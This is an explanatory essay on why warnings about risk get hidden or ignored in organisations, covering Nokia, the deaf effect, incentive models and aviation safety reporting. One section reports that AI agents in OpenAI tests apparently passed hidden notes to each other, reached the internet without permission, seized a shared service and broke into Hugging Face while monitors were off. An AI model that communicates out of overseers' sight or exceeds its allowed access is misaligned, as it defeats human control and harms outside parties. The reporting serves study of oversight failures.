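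The leaders were partly to blame for their own ignorance. When a software manager told them his team couldn't build all the phones they wanted in the time available, they cut his responsibilities and trusted others who said yes. By their own account, they had little expertise in software, so they couldn't tell from a prototype how much work remained.

Nokia's top managers also hid bad news from the people below them. One said he couldn't publicly admit that Symbian, Nokia's main smartphone operating system, was no good, because he feared the effect on sales and thought staff needed to believe in it. Many middle managers had little fear of Apple because they heard their leaders dismiss the iPhone in public and saw strong sales figures. They therefore had less reason to risk an argument about software that seemed good enough to win.

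Some interviewees said that they had not calculated what was best for themselves. One middle manager knew that hiding a problem would hurt him more later, and compared the delay to putting off a visit to the dentist. A modest reward for candour may do little to change such a manager's behaviour, because he already knows that speaking early is in his interest.

Nokia's board later tried to change how its leaders talked to each other. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) summarises Vuori and Huy's follow-up study of 2007 to 2013, which drew on 120 interviews. They concluded that the board increased trust by enforcing new rules for conversations with top managers. It also asked for many strategic options instead of one, so that managers would be less attached to the existing plan.

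### Other explanations for Nokia's decline

In an article on the website Paul Writer, Vuori and Huy reject the three explanations executives usually give for Nokia's fall: inferior technology, complacency, and a failure to see the iPhone coming. Their evidence is strongest against the last. Nokia knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications for it. The chief executive forwarded an email about Nokia's lack of touch screens and asked his subordinates to act. Confidential documents from the time confirm that top managers gave the problem high priority.

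Complacency is harder to rule out. It doesn't describe Nokia's top managers well, but many middle managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile internet connection that Nokia's phones offered. A consultant called Nokia one of the most arrogant companies his colleagues had worked with. Vuori and Huy describe this attitude as low fear of outside threats, which seems close to what others mean by complacency.

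Nokia's own managers said its technology was also weak. Symbian was old and hard to modify, and 40 to 50 phone projects a year competed for changes to it. Vuori and Huy argue that false reports kept leaders from giving the software the time it needed. That may be true, but a replacement would have taken years to develop even if every report had been honest.

The figures in their study suggest that the move from hardware to software hurt other established phone makers too. Between 2007 and 2010, Motorola's share of the mobile phone market fell from 14 to 2 percent, and Sony Ericsson's fell from 9 to 3 percent. Samsung, which adopted Google's Android instead of relying on its own system, did better. Vuori and Huy didn't study fear at these companies, so they can't say how it compared with fear at Nokia. They do discuss Apple, and the comparison suggests that fear does more damage when the leader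 people fear can't check their work. Steve Jobs also frightened his managers, but he understood the iPhone well enough that they would have struggled to mislead him.

The interviews took place after Nokia had lost, so people may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were. The fear explanation also suited both groups, because middle managers could blame their bosses and top managers could say their staff had misled them. Vuori and Huy tried to reduce these problems by asking people at different levels about the same specific events and checking their answers against documents. Some evidence of fear dates from before the outcome was clear, including private notes from 2005 to 2007 and a 2007 news article about frightened staff joining unions.

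The researchers also showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. When they sent a summary to 331 former managers, 37 wrote back, and all but three confirmed the main findings. Nearly nine in ten didn't reply, so the responses are weak evidence of how widely Nokia's managers shared that view.

The interviews give good evidence that managers at Nokia hid delays and that many of them were afraid, especially where top managers admit to the pressure that middle managers describe. They can't establish how often a warning disappeared. They also can't establish how much of Nokia's lost market share was due to fear, because nobody knows how the company would have done if people had reported the delays on time.

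## How leaders react to unwelcome warnings

Some warnings reach senior leaders unaltered. The Nokia software manager's warning did, and executives later cut his responsibilities. A leader who receives a warning may dislike the messenger, disregard the message or punish the messenger, and can do any of these without the others.

If Ruth's full message reaches her vice-president, a rule against retaliation forbids him to give her a poor rating for it. He may still dislike her, and the rule doesn't require him to open the logs.

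### Disliking the messenger

John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, ran eleven experiments on whether people dislike someone who brings them bad news. Psychologists already knew that people think poorly of those who criticise them. Warren (2019) points out in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* that this dislike can be justified, because the critic may have been unfair. The experiments therefore needed a messenger whom nobody could reasonably blame.

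In the first experiment, participants could win an extra $2 depending on whether a number drawn from a hat was odd or even. A research assistant drew the number and handed it to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost rated this colleague as less likeable than winners did, although the colleague had not drawn the number.

The researchers also tested whether losing had simply put people in a bad mood with everyone in the room. They asked participants to imagine a hospital appointment where one nurse told them whether a skin biopsy had found cancer and another was there to book a follow-up visit. Bad news made participants like the first nurse less but didn't lower their opinion of the second. Another experiment showed that this dislike was distinct from people's reaction to information they disagree with.

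An engineer who describes a fault in a meeting may lose some goodwill that an equally informed colleague keeps by staying silent. If so, each has a reason to wait for the other to speak.

John and colleagues think people dislike the bearers of bad news partly because they want to make sense of chance events. Bad news made participants want an explanation, and they disliked the messenger more when the researchers prompted that wish or when the news was unexpected. In one scenario, an airline employee announced a three-hour delay. Participants liked the employee less when they imagined hearing that another plane had taken their flight's slot than when they imagined hearing that flights were still leaving in their scheduled order.

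This is discouraging for anyone who reports an emerging risk, because such a warning is often surprising and unexplained. Tomas knows that three batteries overheated, but not why. The softened reports in the previous section could make things worse for him. A chief executive who has read "on track to ship" for a month will be more surprised by the truth than one who has heard about the problem from the start, and she may resent the person who tells her.

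Participants also invented motives for the messenger. In one experiment, they could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who learned from a research assistant that they had guessed wrong liked her less and thought she had been hoping they would fail, even though she had no influence over the headline.

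That result doesn't show whether the dislike or the suspicion of bad motives came first, since people might dislike the messenger and then find a motive to justify it. The researchers therefore varied the messenger's motives separately from the news in the last two experiments. When participants knew that the messenger meant well, bad news had a smaller effect on how much they disliked the messenger.

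An executive who receives an unwelcome warning can usually find a bad motive behind it if he looks for one. The engineer who sent it may work for a rival team, or may have argued against the product a year ago. It may help a little if she says she wants the release to go well, but a busy executive may not believe her. A manager who forwards her message could add a sentence vouching for her.

### Dislike in a laboratory and retaliation at work

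The participants in these experiments rated a stranger, who in several cases was imaginary. They couldn't cut the messenger's pay or keep her off a project, so the experiments don't show whether they would have. Being rated less likeable is also much less harmful than losing a job.

An executive has motives that the participants in the experiments lacked. The person who read out the losing number asked for nothing, and nobody could have changed the result. Ruth is asking for a delay and implying that somebody in the company made a mistake, so the vice-president has more to resent. But he may also need her help to fix the problem, he knows that her colleagues are watching, and he could get into legal trouble for punishing her. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate the danger to employees who bring bad news.

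The experiments are more useful as a warning to leaders about their own judgement. Participants disliked messengers who had done nothing except deliver bad news, so an executive who feels irritated by an engineer shouldn't take the feeling as evidence that she behaved badly. In one of the experiments, participants also judged the messenger to be less competent. That judgement would be more dangerous than dislike at work, because managers rate their staff on competence, and a manager who thought an engineer less competent because she brought bad news could give her a low rating in good faith.

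John and colleagues also suggest that people may ignore good advice because they dislike the person giving it. They had doctors and patients in mind, but the same could apply to engineers, who often propose a remedy when they deliver bad news.

### How managers rate employees who challenge them

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) found that managers in real workplaces gave lower performance ratings to employees who spoke up to change accepted policies or practices than to those who spoke up to support or defend them.

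The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises the three studies behind this finding. The first used data from store managers and their supervisors at 281 restaurants. Employees who spoke in support of existing practice got better ratings, while those who challenged it were more likely to get poor ones. The raters may not have been penalising dissent, however. Weaker employees may complain more, or struggling stores may give people more to object to.

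In the second study, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read about an employee who either challenged or supported current practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and they were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. Here, participants had no record of earlier poor work that could explain the difference. The sample is small, though, and nobody's pay depended on the ratings.

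In the third study, 204 undergraduates worked in teams of four to plan how a small chain of bookshops would supply a new music department. Team leaders again gave lower ratings to members who challenged them, and were less likely to endorse those members' suggestions. Here, leaders' dislike of challengers seems to go together with disregard for their suggestions, which fits what John and colleagues suspected.

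The role-play compared people who challenged a practice with people who defended it, so it can't show whether the challengers would have done better by keeping quiet, which is the choice Ruth faces. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, a study of performance ratings and involuntary departures, also cites earlier research in which speaking up led to good outcomes because managers valued attempts to improve things. Together, these findings suggest that managers often reward employees for speaking up, but less reliably when the employee says something should change.

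Ruth's message is harder to welcome than most suggestions. MacMillan et al. (2020) distinguish between pointing out an opportunity and warning of possible harm to the organisation. An engineer who proposes a better monitoring tool offers her manager an improvement he can later take some credit for. Ruth is asking her manager to stop something, and if she is right, the best result he can hope for is that the harm is avoided.

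The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports that employees who felt close to their leaders did not raise such concerns more often, and that leaders did not listen to them more readily. The researchers had expected closeness to help in both ways. This seems to conflict with the survey in which trust in a supervisor made people much more willing to expose a failing project. One possible explanation is that trust and closeness differ. An employee may trust a distant boss to be fair but keep quiet with one she likes because she doesn't want to spoil the friendship. A manager who gets on well with his team shouldn't assume that they tell him about risks.

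According to earlier findings also cited in the Notre Dame account, an employee who points out a problem can threaten a manager's ego and may then receive lower ratings. If so, managers who doubt their own ability would probably react worst. That would be a particular problem in new technology, where executives often supervise work they couldn't do themselves, as Nokia's leaders did with software.

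### The deaf effect

Much of what researchers know about ignored warnings began with studies of auditors, whose job is to give them. For *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) interviewed 42 information systems auditors, who check a company's computer projects and the controls on them. He asked about 30 of them whether anyone had reported a troubled project and what happened next. Some had kept quiet because they feared for their careers. Others had reported the trouble, but senior managers had often ignored them, which Keil called the "deaf effect".

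One auditor said the head of his department had recommended in many reports that the company stop a certain system, but senior managers let it continue. He had never seen a company stop a project because of an internal audit report. When he reported what he considered serious weaknesses at a smaller firm, managers promised to study them and set up a task force, which he called "just a token kind of thing". Because a task force can be a sensible first step, an employee may need months to find out that managers don't intend to act.

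Another auditor wrote report after report and took the matter as high as he could. The managers ignored his warning. They took him out to lunch, told him how much they appreciated his efforts, and said they no longer needed him.

Keil suggests that executives who ignore a warning put off a difficult problem, and that some don't want their names attached to a failure. Executives may also not believe the warning. In one of Keil's interviews, an auditor who had tried to convey how serious a project's problems were thought that managers hadn't believed him, largely because the project manager, the head of information systems and someone in operations were telling them something different.

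An executive who is trying to be fair could still misjudge a warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a project is in serious trouble, and then an auditor tells him it is in trouble. He knows that this auditor raises the alarm on 80 percent of troubled projects and 20 percent of sound ones. The alarm is therefore four times as likely if the project is in trouble, so he raises his estimate to 50 percent.

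Three managers then each tell the leader that the project is fine. He believes a manager would say this of 90 percent of sound projects and 30 percent of troubled ones. If he treats the three opinions as independent, each one divides the odds of trouble by 3, and together they divide them by 27. His estimate of the chance of trouble falls below 4 percent, so he thanks the auditor and drops the matter.

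The arithmetic is correct, but his beliefs about the managers may not be. If all three fear the project's sponsor, they would have said the project was fine whatever its condition. He therefore learns nothing from their answers, and his estimate should still be 50 percent. The MUM effect among managers can thus produce the deaf effect in the executive above them. He would do better to ask what each manager had personally checked than to count how many were reassuring.

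Leaders sometimes listened to auditors. One auditor told his audit director he thought a new system could crash the company's core business, and the board eventually cancelled the system. He had thought about quitting before he spoke, and he credited the support of his director and the executives. On another project, outside auditors told the finance and technology chiefs that they would walk out unless things changed, a threat that is easier for an outside firm to make than for an employee who depends on the job.

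Seniority doesn't guarantee that a warning will be taken seriously. Keil cites Helga Drummond's study of Taurus, a failing project to automate how the London Stock Exchange settled trades. The exchange's chief executive wanted to scrap the project but struggled to convince the other decision-makers. He recalled that they were terrified and "wanted to believe I was wrong".

These interviews give only the auditors' side. Keil drew the interviewees from people who had volunteered for a follow-up study about troubled projects, and auditors are more likely to remember ignored warnings that proved right than ones that proved wrong. Some of the managers may have had good reasons to continue. The interviews show several ways companies disregard warnings, but not how often they do it or how often they are wrong to do so.

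### The emails at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 29 September, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carried a New York Times report that two employees had warned top executives months earlier. They had written in emails that they worried nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests.

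According to the full report, which DT Next also published, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures. They also said workers had been raising concerns about the tests for months, and that the company had dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly.

This resembles the deaf effect, although the executives replied and gave a reason. They weighed a release date against a danger nobody could yet measure. Such an answer may also discourage an employee from writing again.

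Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Times the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI was continuing to improve its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some of its AI development. The Times report doesn't quote him disputing the emails or explaining the executives' answer.

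The Times saw the employees' messages, so this part of the story doesn't rest only on memory. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously and without authorisation. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. However, OpenAI's own account supports the employees on one important point. The company wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on the tests that led to the break-in.

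The report mentions no punishment of either employee. If they kept their jobs and standing, OpenAI followed the maxim "don't shoot the messenger" but still didn't act on their warning.

### Signals that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, published in August, describes several earlier signs of trouble besides the two emails. The agents had left notes for each other in a shared software service, and some had reached the internet without permission.

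| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July incident were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
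| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service | Staff took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests, and the next day they connected them to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first three of these signals. Sabin concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

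Those are different failures. The team that saw the message board in May knew something that the leaders responsible for incidents in July did not. The information seems to have been lost on the way up, as happened to Tomas, and leaders can't ignore a warning that hasn't reached them. On 27 June, by contrast, the people on call had many, if not all, of the facts. They investigated, found the board and decided to let the test continue. Calling this the deaf effect may be unfair, because the full significance of the notes became clear only later. It also isn't clear how free they felt to stop a test that executives wanted to finish quickly.

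OpenAI described its responsibility in two slightly different ways on the same day. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The company's shorter public account says that they "should have", which goes further by admitting a mistake.

OpenAI says it has since set clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. For the most severe automated alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which means they will sometimes pause tests unnecessarily.

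### Hacktron and the angry reply

OpenAI's security staff reacted quite differently to a warning from outside. In late July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' accounts and reported the weaknesses they had used. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes their work as part of OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The researchers wanted to help OpenAI and also hoped to gain access to one of its more capable models for security work.

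The researchers told the Times that OpenAI at first objected to their approach. In a shared chat channel, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate OpenAI's vulnerabilities. One of the researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, said they felt OpenAI was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

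According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours. So the company seems to have acted quickly on the warning while its security chief was rebuking the people who brought it. Nearly the opposite happened to the two employees, who got a calm answer but, by their account, no change.

The timing may explain some of the anger. Hacktron says it got in on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Stuckey may also have had a fair complaint about method, since a company can welcome news of a flaw and still object to how far somebody went to prove it. The researchers say they stopped testing as soon as they had access and didn't study or download OpenAI's code. Stuckey's apology suggests he came to regret at least his tone.

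The apology was practical as well as polite. Hacktron's researchers find flaws for a living and can choose which companies to help. Other researchers will have read about the exchange, and some may take a flaw elsewhere if they expect OpenAI to scold them.

Warnings can also stall when no one is hostile to them. Patrick Wardle, of the security non-profit Objective-See Foundation, told the Times that his team reported a serious ChatGPT flaw through the bounty programme in September, but the report languished. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. All of them were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. No one seems to have been angry with Wardle, but he reached the engineers because he knew whom to contact, and someone without those connections might have waited longer.

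### Could the emails have prevented the break-in?

The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI would have avoided the break-in if executives had listened to the two employees. The Times describes the emails in general terms and doesn't give their dates or say which tests or safeguards they concerned. Better monitoring could have meant automated reading of models' reasoning, more staff watching network traffic, or something else that would have missed these agents.

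OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using by August would have detected the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This supports the employees' case, but the estimate may be generous because OpenAI improved its monitoring of such behaviour using what it learned while investigating the break-in. A monitor switched on in the spring, before anyone knew what to look for, might have done worse.

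Somebody also has to decide to stop the test after an alert. Staff received an alert on 27 June, found agents misusing the shared service, and let the test continue. On 5 July they found something worse, but the tests were running again two days later. With the same people under the same pressure to finish, another alert on 9 or 10 July might have led to another repair and restart.

A stronger argument supports acting much earlier. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July ran on a research model that was being trained while the first board existed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one training run that contributed to this model. If someone had noticed the first notes in May and halted the training, the model might never have learned to communicate this way. Nobody has tested this, and monitoring would not have removed the software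 flaws that the agents also relied on, which neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about.

The executives could not have known any of this when they answered the emails, but they knew that two of their employees thought the tests were poorly monitored. They could have asked which tests had no monitor running and what it would take to switch one on. The Times report doesn't say whether anyone asked.

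## What it costs a company to reward early warnings

A company can leave an engineer worse off for giving a warning even if its executives like her and believe her. Companies often can't see how hard a project's manager works, so they pay him for success instead. If he admits early that the project will probably fail, and the company cancels it, he loses his chance of the bonus. On average he would have earned more by keeping quiet, even though nobody decided to punish him.

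The company could pay an employee for the warning, but *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) explains why this is more expensive than it looks.

### Paying for success and paying for candour

In their model, the company first announces what it will pay for each outcome. The manager then decides how hard to work, which the company can't observe. Partway through, he privately learns the project's chance of success. Hard work makes it more likely that this chance is good, but doesn't guarantee it. He reports what he has learned, truthfully or not, and the company cancels the project or lets it run. If it runs, everyone sees whether it succeeds.

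Suppose success earns him a bonus of 100 and failure earns nothing, and he learns that the project has a 20 percent chance. Silence is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 to him. A warning will end the project, so it must pay at least 20 or he will say nothing. In general,

payment for a warning = cutoff × success bonus

where the cutoff is the chance of success below which the company wants to cancel.

This payment also goes to managers whose projects are in a worse state. The table shows an invented company where a project can turn out sound, shaky or hopeless, depending partly on how carefully the manager worked.

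| Project | Chance of success | Share if manager is careful | Share if manager is careless | Expected pay for silence | Expected pay if a warning earns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 70% | 30% | 80 | 80 |
| Shaky | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20 | 20 |
| Hopeless | 0% | 10% | 40% | 0 | 20 |

The payment raises a careful manager's expected earnings from 60 to 62 and a careless manager's from 30 to 38. This reduces the gain from working carefully from 30 to 24, because a manager who has let his project become hopeless can collect 20 for admitting it.

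If the manager needs the full 30 to work carefully, the company has to raise the success bonus to 125, which raises the payment for a warning to 25. A careful manager can then expect to earn 77.5, so hearing about bad projects early costs the company an extra 17.5 in pay per project.

Levitt and Snyder attribute this cost to lost evidence: once the company cancels a project, nobody can find out whether it would have succeeded, and the result would have been the company's only clue to how hard the manager had worked. If the company can use the warning without affecting the result, the warning costs nothing extra. For example, the company might license another firm's technology as a backup while its own project continues. Safety warnings usually cost more because acting on them tends to mean stopping or delaying the project.

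### Losing projects that a company should finish

In Levitt and Snyder's solution, the manager earns most if the project succeeds, less if he gives an honest warning and the company cancels the project, and least if it fails without warning.

They also find that the company should let some projects run even though it expects to lose money on them. Suppose a success earns the invented company 1,000 and a failure loses it 300. A shaky project then loses 40 on average, and a hopeless one loses 300. Cancelling both kinds saves an average of 38 per project started, but the extra pay costs 17.5, leaving 20.5.

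The company could instead offer a token payment for warnings. Managers with hopeless projects would report them, since they have no bonus to lose, while managers with shaky projects would keep quiet. Cancelling only the hopeless projects saves 30 and adds almost nothing to pay, so this company is better off not hearing about its shaky projects.

If a failure costs 500 instead of 300, cancelling both kinds becomes the better choice. It saves 90, or 72.5 after the extra pay, while cancelling only the hopeless ones saves 50. But if the extra loss of 200 falls on customers or strangers, a company that looks only at its own accounts will ignore it, still choose the token payment, and pay for too few warnings.

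A promise to let losing projects run is also hard to keep, because an executive who learns from an honest report that a project is losing will want to cancel it, and managers can foresee this. Levitt and Snyder find that a company that can't commit to this promise may do better not to ask for warnings. They suggest that it could leave the decision to cancel to the manager, or move a team off site with its own budget and authority. Because these arrangements keep senior people from stepping in, they suit a commercial gamble better than a product that might hurt someone.

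A company can get bad news more cheaply from someone who didn't cause it. Levitt and Snyder give the example of independent auditors, who have no reason to hide a problem they had no part in. But an auditor who later realises that he missed a fraud has a reason to hide it.

The model assumes that managers care only about their average pay and that pay can't fall below a fixed minimum. A more cautious manager might accept less than 20 for a warning, because the payment is certain and the bonus isn't. One who expects colleagues to resent him might want more. The model leaves out the fear of resentment and the other downsides in the employee's decision rule. Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test the model, so they compared it with examples.

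When staff warn of a problem early, their manager learns the project's prospects without having to investigate. Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018), in *When and How to Reward Bad News*, modelled an employee who chooses between looking for proof that a project works and looking for a fatal flaw. He earns a wage only while the search lasts, so finding the flaw ends that income. They conclude that the company should pay either nothing for bad news or as much as it pays for good news. If it pays less than he would earn by carrying on, he puts off looking for the flaw.

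Paying for bad news can make sense when a project looks promising at the start, because the company will then rarely have to pay. But staff may spend too much time hunting for flaws. Kuvalekar and Ravi note that some might even invent flaws or sabotage the project, although they didn't model this.

### Why companies stop staff going over a manager's head

A company could also get more warnings by letting staff bypass their managers, as in the example of Tomas and the overheating batteries, but many companies discourage this. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) gives one reason, which is that managers often choose and train their own staff. This reason is unrelated to how busy executives are.

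An employee who is better than her manager may be able to prove it to senior executives and take his job. The manager can protect himself by hiring weaker people or by not training the good ones. If the company forbids staff to bypass him, a talented subordinate is less of a threat, and he has more reason to hire one.

Friebel and Raith compare complete openness with a strict chain of command in a company where senior executives have no control over hiring. The strict chain is more profitable if openness has no other benefits and the future matters no more than the present. Under complete openness, a weak manager makes sure to hire a weak subordinate, who can't credibly claim to be better than the manager. Executives then learn nothing about the manager from open communication, and they also have a worse employee.

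Under a strict chain of command, executives find out less about which managers are bad, and they lose anything else that staff would have told them directly. In Friebel and Raith's model, the larger these other benefits of direct communication are, the more open the company should be. Warnings about hazards are one such benefit, so the argument for a strict chain seems weakest at companies whose products could do serious harm.

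A warning about a hazard often reflects badly on a manager too. Even if Ruth wrote to the vice-president about the unread mailbox without mentioning her manager, the vice-president might wonder why her manager hadn't noticed it in six weeks.

A company can make managers feel safer in other ways. It could promise severance pay to a manager whose unit did well but who lost his job after a subordinate exposed him. If the payment covered everything he stood to lose, he would have no reason to hire badly, and the company could allow complete openness. This is expensive when managers earn far more than they could elsewhere. The company could also move hiring to a central department, but managers usually know best whom they need, and they would still control their subordinates' careers. A rule against taking one's own boss's job only partly protects the boss, because the company might still dismiss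 him.

Friebel and Raith support their argument mostly with observations from the management literature and don't test their model's predictions. They cite a 1997 survey of 305 firms, only 9 percent of which had subordinates appraise their managers, and a warning from other researchers that managers may retaliate for bad appraisals. This evidence fits their theory, but firms may have had other reasons to avoid such appraisals.

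### Noise and self-serving complaints

A company that makes it safe to report problems may receive many reports that lead nowhere. Some will be honest mistakes. Critics also worry that poor performers will file complaints to make themselves harder to dismiss, and cash awards for whistleblowers raise a similar concern.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment that tested whether protecting staff who report misconduct encourages false claims. Participants played employers, who could commit misconduct and dismiss staff; employees, who could report misconduct; or prosecutors, who decided whether to investigate. In one version, filing a report protected the employee from dismissal, which gave unproductive employees a reason to make false claims.

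Protection led employees to report more misconduct, but prosecutors became less willing to act on reports, and the expected improvements in detection and deterrence didn't appear. An earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection*, blamed fraudulent claims for weakening prosecutors' incentive to investigate. The researchers later concluded that baseless claims couldn't fully explain the change. Investigators may therefore discount reports from protected staff more than false reports justify.

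The experiment gave unproductive employees an unusually strong reason to complain, because the employer couldn't dismiss anyone who had filed a report. A rule that forbids only retaliation gives them less reason to complain, although an employer may struggle to prove that it dismissed someone for another reason. Complaints made for selfish reasons can also be true. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a practitioner who had found "some merit" in issues that marginal performers raised to protect themselves.

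Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties rose too. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a seminar abstract, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9 percent if whistleblowers never lost their jobs. The rise in violations suggests that at least some of the extra complaints had merit, but it doesn't show what share did.

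Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They summarised an earlier draft in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Firms whose reporting systems were one standard deviation busier had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. This pattern would be surprising if most reports were noise. But more profitable firms also tended to have busier systems, and well-run firms may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

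### What false alarms cost

A company can estimate how many false alarms it should accept. Suppose staff raise 1,000 concerns in a year, ten of them serious. An initial screening catches nine of the ten but also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones, which leaves 108 to investigate. At an illustrative $20,000 each, the investigations cost $2.16 million.

More than nine in ten investigations will find nothing serious, and the company pays $240,000 for each serious problem it finds. The investigations are worth the money if finding a serious problem avoids an average loss of more than $240,000. If the company can prevent the loss only half the time, the average loss has to be above $480,000.

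The tenth serious concern is among the 892 that the screening passed over. Investigating all of them would cost $17.84 million, which would make sense only if that one problem could do more damage than that.

The answer also depends on how rare serious problems are and how many harmless concerns staff report along with them. The table keeps the same screening and cost per investigation.

| Situation | Cases investigated | Serious problems found | Total cost | Cost per serious problem |
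|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten serious concerns in 1,000 | 108 | 9 | $2.16 million | $240,000 |
| One serious concern in 1,000 | about 101 | 0.9 on average | $2.02 million | $2.24 million |
| Ten serious concerns and twice as many harmless ones | 207 | 9 | $4.14 million | $460,000 |
| The same, but investigators can handle only 108 | 108 | 4.7 on average | $2.16 million | $460,000 |

If serious problems are a tenth as common, the avoidable loss has to be more than nine times as large to justify investigating warnings. Investigations could still be worthwhile for a company whose product might injure thousands of people, but not for one that risks only a few refunds.

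In the last row, investigators pick cases at random because they can't get through them all. The budget is the same as in the first row, but they miss about half of the serious problems that the screening caught. If each missed problem could cost the company $5 million, the company risks more than $21 million in avoidable losses to save $1.98 million on investigations. Delay would add to these losses, since a warning about next week's release is much less useful in a month.

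A quick check before the full investigation can lower the total cost. Suppose that for $1,000 per case, someone could phone the employee, look at the evidence and rule out half of the 99 harmless cases without dismissing any serious ones. The total in the first row would fall from $2.16 million to about $1.28 million.

Suppose the company instead punishes people whose concerns turn out to be harmless. This halves the number of harmless concerns, but three of the ten employees with serious ones also keep quiet because they can't be sure they are right. The company saves about $1.04 million on investigations and finds 2.7 fewer serious problems on average. It loses money overall if each missed problem costs it more than about $387,000.

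## Penalty-free reporting and blameless reviews

A company that wants staff to report risks they are unsure about has to promise not to punish them for it. Staff have little reason to trust a general promise, because they can't know how managers will interpret it when a warning costs the company money. In American aviation, the promise is specific enough that pilots can check whether it covers them before they report.

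### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

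The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for such a system. It asked NASA to run it, because NASA doesn't investigate or penalise pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Anyone can use it to report an incident or a hazard, though most reports come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, cabin crew, controllers and mechanics.

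According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes names and anything else that could identify the people involved. It date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts add selected anonymized reports to a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

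The receipt is useful if the FAA learns about the incident some other way. A pilot who strays into closed airspace has broken a rule, and a controller may have seen her do it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still find that she committed a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
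- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA gets two protections. The FAA won't ask NASA for her report or use it against her, and it waives the penalty if it learns of the violation from another source. If she broke the rule deliberately, she loses only the waiver. Her report stays anonymous, but her receipt for it won't spare her a penalty if the FAA finds out from someone else. Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA leaves the names in and sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with copies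 of both to the FAA.

Because accidents are excluded, two pilots can make the same mistake and only the one lucky enough to avoid an accident gets the waiver. One reason for the exclusion may be that accidents have their own investigators, who need to know who was flying.

The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. But the FAA waives only its own penalties, so an airline that learns of a mistake from a plane's flight data could still discipline the pilot. Conklin (2024) warns in *Voluntary Aerospace Safety Reports & Employee Discipline* that the immunity under a related FAA programme also has limits.

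### Why more reports need not mean more danger

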